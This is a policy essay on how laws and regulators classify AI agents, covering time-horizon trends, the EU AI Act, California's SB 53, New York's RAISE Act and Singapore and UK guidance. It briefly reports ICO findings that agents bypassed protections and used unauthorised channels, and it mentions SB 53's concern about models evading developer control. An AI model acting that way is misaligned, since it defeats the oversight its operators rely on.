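Progress in AI also requires computation for experiments. Researchers may spend an afternoon coding and then wait a week for a training run. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up is the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the increase in computation to the power 0.45. With computation unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive.

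Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to a larger figure. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If the growth of training runs has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the labour speed-up must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Later improvements are also harder to find, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.

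Cotra gives labour nearly the same weight as Greenblatt does, so most of the difference between their calculations comes from separating algorithms from training runs and from allowing for harder discoveries. Neither calculation is precise enough for a legal threshold, but both imply that a regulator who waits for overall progress to double will act late. Kwa estimates that AI would be doing more than 90% of the coding by then.

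### A rule that takes 18 months

Suppose a legislature begins drafting a rule when the best agents have a time horizon of 40 hours, and the rule takes effect 18 months later. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, horizons double five times by then and grow 32-fold, to 1,280 hours. At the older doubling time of seven months, they grow about sixfold, to roughly 240 hours.

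| Time until the rule applies | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 36 months | 1,024-fold | 35-fold |

To cover only the strongest agents on the rule's first day, a drafter would have to set the threshold between 240 and 1,280 hours without knowing which trend would continue. A threshold left at 40 hours might cover a large part of the market. At Epoch AI's rate, the price of achieving a given benchmark score would also have fallen about 47-fold.

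Errors in measurement matter less than this delay. According to ErnestScribbler, errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3, which equals 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the faster rate. If a legislature waited six months for a perfect measurement, horizons would grow at that rate by more than the error it was trying to remove. But a factor of 2.3 can still determine whether the law applies to a company whose model is close to the threshold.

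The regulator may also start late because developers use new models internally before releasing them. At the faster rate, each month of internal use corresponds to about 21% growth in the horizon.

### The case for a slowdown

These calculations assume that the trend continues, and there are good reasons it might not, including cost. Kwa puts the growth in computation at about threefold a year. Three more years at that rate would require 27 times as much, and spending can't rise like that forever, even if chips get cheaper.

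Reinforcement learning may also have sped up progress temporarily. A developer that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 20 and increase its total by only 19%. If reinforcement learning already takes half, the same increase makes the total more than ten times as large. Companies that can no longer expand reinforcement learning without greatly increasing their total computation will have to find improvements elsewhere.

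Training on tasks that a program can check may also stop producing general progress, and the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon may be an early sign of this. If models improve mainly at what their training can score, the invoice agent could become perfect at matching documents and still accept a well-written lie from a supplier.

Companies could deliberately slow down, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for in September 2026. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. One such delay probably has little effect, partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median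 of two to three days. A pause that covered every leading company and their research would do much more, but nobody has agreed to one.

So far, the slowdown has not appeared in METR's measurements. Mowshowitz also reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the details of its bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the evidence that would most help them judge whether the pace will last.

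### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

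Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year. They scored 94% by September.

This record is a reason to distrust cautious forecasts, but it is biased towards predictions that are easy to score, such as those about revenue or a mathematics test. Mathematics is also one of the fields in which models have improved fastest. Forecasts about judgement or office work might have a different record.

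Totals can also give a false impression of acceleration. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, the total grew faster even if neither company did.

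Like other forecasters, people who study AI closely have underestimated its progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year, already above the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours. By November, the best models could complete tasks as long as a working week, two-thirds longer than Cotra predicted. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference is less than three months of progress.

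## What laws and regulators now use to classify agents

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States rely mostly on facts that a company knows without running a test, such as how much computation it used to train a model, what purpose it sells a system for, or how much revenue it earns. They do not grade agents by time horizon or autonomy level. Many mention autonomy, but usually as a factor to consider and seldom as a threshold that triggers a duty.

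### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to any "AI system". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the definition: a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions. The Act requires some independence from people but doesn't distinguish degrees of it. Both versions of the invoice agent qualify, as does an ordinary chatbot. The program that sends every invoice through fixed steps and uses a model only to read the amount probably qualifies too.

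The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the term has no legal definition, but that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents. This avoids the dispute over the word, and means that the duties that apply to a system depend on its purpose and the model it uses, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary.

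### Duties that depend on use

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It can also qualify if its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it for a listed use. The listed areas include critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and border control, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

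Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so both versions of the invoice agent fall outside the class. They would stay outside it even if the firm raised the limit for payments without approval from €500 to €5 million. An agent that ranks job applicants falls inside the class, even if a person approves everything it does.

The human role can affect whether a system intended for a listed use counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts such a system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. An agent that sorts job applications into folders by department could qualify unless it also profiles the applicants, since the Act always treats profiling of individuals in a listed use as high-risk.

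The provider makes the first assessment, and national authorities supervise it. The assessment depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the draft guidelines, a general assistant counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

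A customer can become responsible too. If the firm used its invoice agent to rank job applicants, it would change the agent's intended purpose and could acquire the provider's duties. Splitting the work between several agents would not help the firm avoid those duties, because the draft treats an orchestrating agent and the agents it directs towards a high-risk decision as one system. This is stricter than giving a group of agents the highest grade of any member.

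Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures for high-risk systems to match each system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act gives no scale for this, so the provider of a highly autonomous system has to work out which measures are appropriate.

The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses without a new law, by adopting a delegated act under powers the original law gives it. Article 7 requires the Commission, when it considers adding a use, to take into account how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. The Commission can therefore list a use partly because the systems involved act autonomously, but the listing then covers every system with that purpose, however closely people supervise it.

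The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems on the market before their cut-off date come under most of the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For agents, someone will have to decide whether a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant change.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have also covered agents that interact with people, so an invoice agent that e-mails a supplier may have to tell the supplier that it is software. The Act also prohibits AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. The Commission advises that developers may need to build safeguards against this into their agents.

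### Computation as a stand-in for capability

The Act regulates the model inside an agent separately. Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises whenever the best models improve, but it includes no number that developers can check their models against.

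The Act supplies the number through a presumption. As the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page puts it, a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on decimal numbers. A developer can estimate this total before training starts. For a typical language model, the usual approximation is

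C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training uses about four more to work out the adjustments. An invented model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

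Because developers plan their computation in advance, the Act expects them to know early that a model will meet the computation threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. Regulators don't have to run a benchmark first, and two accountants with the same records should calculate nearly the same amount of computation.

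Training computation can serve as a proxy for capability because models with larger training runs have generally been more capable than others from the same period. But it covers only training, so it leaves out the agent's scaffold, its tools and the number of attempts it makes at a task, any of which can improve its results.

The same gap affects companies that build on someone else's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The vendor of the invoice agent could write a much better scaffold without using any training computation. The guidelines do cover some indirect routes. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller variant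 still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did.

A developer whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can also contest the presumption by arguing, based on the model's capabilities, that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria to consider, including the model's size, training data, number of users and benchmark results. Under benchmarks and evaluations, it also includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission considers that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

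That is the clearest role the Act gives to autonomy, but it has two limits. The Annex sets no minimum score for autonomy, so the Commission would have to justify each decision. Its criteria also apply to the model, whereas the two versions of the invoice agent differ in their scaffold.

The Commission must update the 10^25 figure by delegated act when technology changes, and it can revise the Annex XIII criteria the same way. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. That is quick for legislation but slow compared with how fast agents' time horizons are growing, and drafting the change takes additional time.

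Some of the Commission's advisers want autonomy to count for more. On 16 November 2026, its scientific and ethics advisory groups published a joint statement on the next phase of AI. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they recommend stronger testing and oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Such a rule would treat version 2 more strictly than version 1, whereas the high-risk list does not. The statement is advisory and does not change the Act.

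### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but be exempt under the California act.

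A second trigger is the developer's revenue. Frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a report when they release a frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of a full framework, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, however strong its model.

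SB 53 uses autonomy to help define the harm that developers covered by the law must plan for, but not to determine which developers it covers. That harm is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. A model can contribute to such an incident by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as theft if a person did it. It can also contribute by evading the control of its developer or user. The vendor and the firm in the invoice example have no duties under the law, though the company that trained their model may.

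Developers measure for themselves whether they meet the law's thresholds, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must issue a report recommending whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The department cannot change the thresholds itself, so any update it recommends has to pass the legislature.

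New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the version the legislature first passed, a developer's duties depended partly on spending more than $100 million on computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them. A company can now do one calculation for both states, but the thresholds will differ again if California revises its figures and New York does not.

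### Federal work on agents

The US government has paid more attention to agents specifically, through work on voluntary standards that concerns agents' authority more than their autonomy. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for evidence on how to secure AI agents. It limited the request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which would cover both versions of the invoice agent but not an assistant that only reads and summarises. In February the centre began a wider initiative on agent standards, and NIST consulted on how to give agents identities and permissions that other software can check.

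US agencies also contributed to joint advice from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies warn that cyber risk rises with autonomy, and recommend using agents mainly for low-risk tasks without broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations following the advice would have to decide for themselves whether a task such as paying a €480 invoice is low-risk.

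Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need a measure of growth that a company could not easily dispute. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law.

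### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but existing laws still apply to whatever an agent does.

It asks organisations to assess each use of an agent before deployment. The factors include whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can only read or also change things, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and whether it follows a set procedure or uses its own judgement. An organisation can then reduce the risk by limiting the agent's tools or its autonomy. This approach treats authority and autonomy separately, much as the invoice example does.

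The framework also recommends defining when a person must approve an action. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, for unusual behaviour, and for actions that exceed limits set by the user, such as a maximum purchase. Version 1 follows this advice closely. Treating payments below €500 differently, as Version 2 does, would need a justification, such as a dependable way to recover the money. Organisations should also check whether human oversight works in practice, because people come to trust a system that has been reliable.

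Under Singapore's framework, the organisation that deploys the agent does all the measuring, and it doesn't have to reach a set score or obtain a certificate. Singapore describes the framework as a living document and can revise it at any time. Revising it is much easier than amending a statute, partly because no company loses a legal right when the text changes.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law, so its regulators apply existing law to agents. The competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how current rules apply to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. Under this approach, a firm that deploys an agent does not become less responsible as the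 agent becomes more autonomous. In a letter of 16 November (DRCF, 2026), the four regulators told ministers what they expect from firms that bring such agents to market.

*The future of agentic AI*, a March 2026 DRCF paper about possible developments, includes a five-level autonomy scale. The law firm Ashurst describes the levels as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor, with the last two still largely theoretical. No legal duty depends on the scale. The paper focuses more on what people can do when an agent harms them. For example, a customer may find it difficult to contest an agent's refusal to give a refund if nobody can explain the decision.

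Businesses have asked regulators not to divide software into agentic and non-agentic tools. Wiggin, another law firm, reports that businesses would prefer duties that fit the risk, based on both what a system does and how autonomous it is. Companies have an interest in flexible rules, but a binary test would also be difficult to apply because it depends on defining "agentic".

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been the most active of the four. On 8 October 2026 it disclosed that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that in some cases agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said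 that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

The ICO opened a call for evidence the same day and closed it on 20 November. The 37-page document covers six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. For each theme, the ICO explains what it thinks current law requires and asks how companies manage in practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The document is not legally binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO had already invited evidence on agents for that code on its *Next steps* page.

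UK data protection law already contains a trigger based on autonomy. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that makes a significant decision about a person without "meaningful human involvement" must tell them about the decision and allow them to contest it and obtain human intervention. The EU's data protection regulation has had a similar rule since 2018 for decisions based solely on automated processing.

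Suppose the firm lets version 2 refuse small invoices as well as pay them, and version 2 refuses one from a self-employed plumber who needs the money for rent. The safeguards apply if the effect on the plumber is significant enough. In version 1 an employee makes the decision, so the safeguards do not apply as long as the employee really considers it. An employee who clicks through 300 invoices in a morning is probably not meaningfully involved, and version 1 would then be in the same legal position as version 2.

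This test depends on what people do, whereas the levels of Feng and colleagues depend on how a developer designs the agent. The test is closer to the actual degree of control but harder to apply, because the evidence is in the firm's records of who opened which invoice and for how long. The organisation makes the first judgement, and the ICO can investigate it. Ministers can also settle by regulation, without a new act of Parliament, whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

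### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Capability thresholds are more common in AI companies' safety policies than in statutes. SB 53 gives some of these policies legal force. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer may change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

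Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy and AI research show how quickly such measures go out of date. In October 2024 its policy included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. A little over a year later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon within that range, by METR's estimate. The policy also had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. In July 2026 Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier rate of progress in AI.

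The new threshold concerns an effect on the world, so a model cannot pass or fail it in a test. It is disputed whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic's August risk report put the effect below a factor of two, but METR, which derived a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the report, considers it plausible that the July models had already met the threshold.

Part of the difficulty is that "AI-driven" is ambiguous. METR's later main estimate is that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with AI causing about 80% of the increase. Given that estimate, the threshold could mean at least three things.

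| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total progress, whatever the cause | 1.9 | Just below 2 |
| The earlier rate plus the increase caused by AI | 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 | About 1.7 |
| Progress with AI compared with progress without it | 1.9 ÷ 1.18 | About 1.6 |

On the second reading, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate before AI's share of the increase was enough to double that rate. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold on both of the first two readings. If AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, a comparison with that period understates AI's total effect.

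The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, and more data of the same kind would not settle what the threshold's wording means. A rule for how to act under uncertainty would help more. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic decides for itself whether to treat the 2026 threshold the same way. METR's interval would then be enough to count the threshold as crossed, but if Anthropic waits for proof that the factor exceeds two, the threshold could count as uncrossed for months while progress accelerates.

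OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a similar problem at a higher level. It says AI self-improvement is "critical" when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Anyone applying that threshold has to decide which two models are a generation apart.

### What triggers a duty

| Rule | Trigger | Who measures first | Who can change the trigger |
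|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Use | The provider | The Commission, by delegated act |
| EU systemic-risk rules for models | Computation, or capability including autonomy | The developer; the Commission can designate | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California's SB 53 | Computation; revenue for the fullest duties | The developer | The legislature, after yearly advice |
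| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Computation and revenue | The developer | The legislature |
| US federal standards work on agents | None | Nobody | NIST |
| Singapore's framework | None; autonomy is one risk factor | The organisation using the agent | The authority that wrote it |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Autonomy, if the decision significantly affects a person | The organisation using the agent | Parliament; ministers can define human involvement |
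| Anthropic's July 2026 threshold | Capability, judged by its effect on AI progress | Anthropic | Anthropic |

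## Whether a fixed baseline can work

Each of these triggers can be changed, whether by a legislature, an agency or the company itself. Some researchers want regulators to update them often, while others want at least part of the baseline to stay the same for years.

The argument against a fixed baseline has four premises. Agents improve faster than governments revise rules. The tests that track this improvement saturate and lack stable units. One model can have many capability and autonomy profiles, depending on how people use it. A published threshold gives companies a reason to build systems that stay just under it. If all four premises are true, a baseline that regulators set once will soon cover the wrong systems. Evidence supports each premise, but some premises count against a fixed definition, some against a fixed scale and some only against a fixed threshold.

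### Agents improve faster than rules

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations in training, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 165 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Not all of them would come under EU law, since some developers will never offer their models in the EU. But the threshold would apply to a large part of the market, rather than to a few exceptional models as it once did.

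That growth doesn't prove the threshold wrong. If a model trained with 10^25 operations can help someone cause a disaster, it can still do so when 164 other models can too. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of computation or from how a model compares with the best ones. If the absolute amount matters, the regulator can keep the threshold, but it needs to hire more staff or reduce what it requires of developers of the less risky models.

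This reply is convincing for harms that are no easier to prevent than before, but weaker where defences improve along with the models. A model that could write fake invoices that fool every bank in 2026 may fail against the fraud checks of 2028, and a rule that still treated it as exceptional would waste the regulator's time.

The premise therefore counts against fixed capability thresholds, but only for some harms. It does not affect a scale based on who approves an agent's actions, because a stronger model does not change what approval means.

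### Tests saturate and change their units

METR's January suite could not rank models with time horizons above 16 hours. When the longest time horizon was about 12 hours, the blogger foxphilip wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that "we've just lost our yardstick". METR has since added longer tasks. No capability index has equal units, so a one-point gain can represent a different increase in capability at different points on the scale.

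A threshold requires less of a test than a ranking does. A driving examiner can decide who passes without knowing whether one driver is twice as good as another. A regulator with an eight-hour threshold needs many tasks of about that length, and the test still works after every new model passes it. Keeping the test the same is harder. Developers may train on tasks that become public, and a new suite can move a model across the threshold, as METR's new suite did with GPT-5. A regulator would have to keep a set of tasks secret and use the same set for years.

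The premise is therefore a serious problem for a fixed capability scale meant to rank the best models, but a smaller one for a single threshold set far below their level.

foxphilip advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's chart more than the latest value. That is good advice for deciding how urgently to act, but no single company is responsible for the slope, so it can't determine which company has a duty. It could still determine how strict the rules are for everyone. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis to the systems that AI companies use internally. When the combined risk score of the leading companies rose unusually fast, their safeguards would tighten, much as bank regulators can demand larger reserves of capital during a credit boom. Mehta would measure the rise over weeks or a few quarters, not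 the several years that are normal in banking.

### One model has many profiles

Engin and Hand point out in *Toward Adaptive Categories* (2025) that the same model can summarise articles or support clinical decisions, so a risk grade for the model gives little information about either use. A system's role can also change while its category stays the same. They describe credit-scoring tools that lenders classified as decision support. Human reviewers increasingly deferred to these tools, which came to make the decisions in practice.

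A legislator can avoid the first problem by regulating each use, as the EU's high-risk list does, or each configuration, as an autonomy certificate would. Reviewers' growing deference to the system is harder to address, because no tool or setting changes to prompt a new assessment. To detect it, a regulator would need to know how often reviewers overrule the system.

Engin and Hand propose continuously tracking who makes the decisions, how far the system runs without intervention and who is accountable. They would also watch for critical points, such as when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. The invoice firm might pass that point when its employee goes from 30 approvals a morning to 300.

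They do not want to abolish categories. One system they take as a model is credit scoring, where lenders keep the same measure of creditworthiness but move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. Their evidence is mainly against a fixed definition that makes the model itself what is regulated, and against grading a system only once.

### Companies design to the threshold

Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn from experience which strategy pays best and copy successful rivals. Their strategies range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The simulation compares a vague legal limit with a clear one that software can read, then adds three ways of revising the clear limit.

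| Rule | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (model's own scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Clear, revised when harm or crowding rises | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Clear, revised by a regulator that learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 0.183 |
| Clear, revised, with randomised audits and a check on harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

In the simulation, a clear limit led more firms to operate close to it. The costs and rewards are invented, so the simulation shows that this can happen under plausible assumptions, but not how often it does. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) raise a similar concern about real AI law, because a model's capabilities can grow without its training computation crossing the legal threshold.

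But ordinary revision hardly reduced the crowding. The regulator that learned by trial and error reduced it more, but also changed the rules far more, which would make planning difficult. Gaming is therefore a better argument for not relying on the threshold alone than for simply replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones. In the last of He's designs, most of the benefit came from the check on harm, which let the regulator intervene when a firm was harming consumers, even if the firm was within the limit. For invoice agents, a regulator could investigate any firm whose agent lost more than €10,000 a year to forgeries, whatever the agent's payment limit.

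Gaming is a problem for every published threshold, fixed or moving. It also affects definitions, since a vendor can call its agent an "assistant".

### The case for fixity

A stable rule lets companies plan. If the vendor of the invoice agent knows that payments above €500 will need approval for the next ten years, it can build the approval step into its product and train customers to use it. Engin and Hand accept this point, although they favour adaptive rules. They compare regulation to fitting a statistical model, which misses real patterns if it is too rigid and fits random noise if it is too flexible. A legal duty that appeared and disappeared with each of METR's corrections would be fitting noise.

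Stable categories also make it possible to compare systems over time. Engin and Hand mention that changes to the diagnostic thresholds for autism in 1987 and 1994 directly affected how many people were diagnosed. Anyone who looked only at the totals could have mistaken the effect of the new thresholds for a change in how common autism was. A regulator that redefined "high autonomy" every year would have the same difficulty telling whether agents were becoming more autonomous.

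Boddy and Joseph are among the clearest defenders of fixed limits. They want pre-release tests tied to standard levels of agency, so that regulators can compare companies as crash tests let them compare cars. They also want a maximum level that no developer may exceed, which they compare to emission standards and limits on nuclear material. But governments regularly tighten emission standards, so that example supports a common scale better than it supports a fixed limit. The probes they would use to measure agency are also unproven.

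Another argument for a fixed baseline is that every revision gives companies a chance to lobby. Mehta gives the example of the American rules for deciding which financial firms are important enough to need extra supervision. Regulators tightened them in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the change. But companies can also lobby before a law takes effect, and a fixed rule then preserves whatever they won. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties even though these were set in a statute.

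The best argument for a fixed baseline concerns scales of human roles. Zheng and colleagues compare an agent to an employee who can do a task alone but still has to ask first. The employee's growing skill doesn't change what "has to ask" means. Under the ExxonMobil scale, a company can move a system from advising to acting under supervision as its recovery procedures improve, and move it back if conditions worsen, without redefining either level. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 levels can still classify both versions of the invoice agent.

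The duties attached to such a scale may become outdated before the scale does. Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular forms of supervision, such as approval of every action, and favors rules that focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from fewer mandatory approvals, but its experiment with planted dangerous commands supports its view. A legislator could keep "a person approves each payment" as a level on the scale for decades and still find that requiring such approval achieves little.

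### Five ways to build a baseline

A fixed capability threshold applies duties to every model or agent above a set number, such as 10^26 training operations or a 40-hour time horizon. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect because they divide companies into two groups, while most risks rise gradually. It recommends a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Computation is easy to measure, but its link to capability has weakened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training computation as a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while running have become more important. A time horizon is closer to what deserves scrutiny but much harder to measure.

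**Fixed autonomy levels with duties attached** would let a law require, for example, a certificate and live monitoring for any agent at L4. The levels can last, and a company knows which one it is designing for. An inspector can check the approval steps in the scaffold and settings, but not whether the approver is attentive. The comparison with autonomous vehicles is limited because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, their certification is specific to one activity, whereas people can adapt an agent to many. Duties based on the level alone would be too light for an L4 agent that pays suppliers or too heavy for one that sorts holiday photographs, so they have to depend on the use as well.

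**A fixed procedure with revised numbers** keeps the measure and the timetable constant while the threshold moves. Mehta proposes reviewing the information that companies report at least once a year, with a faster route for emergencies. The same timetable could work for a threshold, but time horizons currently grow about tenfold a year, so the emergency route would be important. Companies would know when the threshold might change but not its new value. Mehta suggests "guided discretion" for the safeguards that tighten during a surge. The regulator would make the final decision but would have to respond openly to a public indicator, which would make lobbying easier to see.

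In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human, and raise the limit based on evidence instead of on a fixed schedule. In the simplest version, agents may take ten actions if all sequences of up to nine have proved to be very low-risk. The aim is to prevent catastrophes, including human extinction, by prohibiting sequences of thousands or millions of actions until shorter ones have proved safe. Osogami prefers counting actions to counting the computation an agent uses while it runs, partly because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, which makes it unclear where a run begins and ends.

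An agent can log its own actions, so counting them is easier than measuring a time horizon. But the rule depends on developers having already excluded actions that are harmful on their own, such as a €5 million payment to a fraudster, which would count as a sequence of one. The regulator would also have to define an action, or vendors could combine ten steps into one command.

**A threshold relative to the frontier** covers the systems closest to the current best. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator finds the largest existing training run every three months, then covers any new model that uses at least a tenth as much computation. Their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, show why this approach is attractive.

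| Year | Total models above 10^25 operations by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 16 (7–31) |
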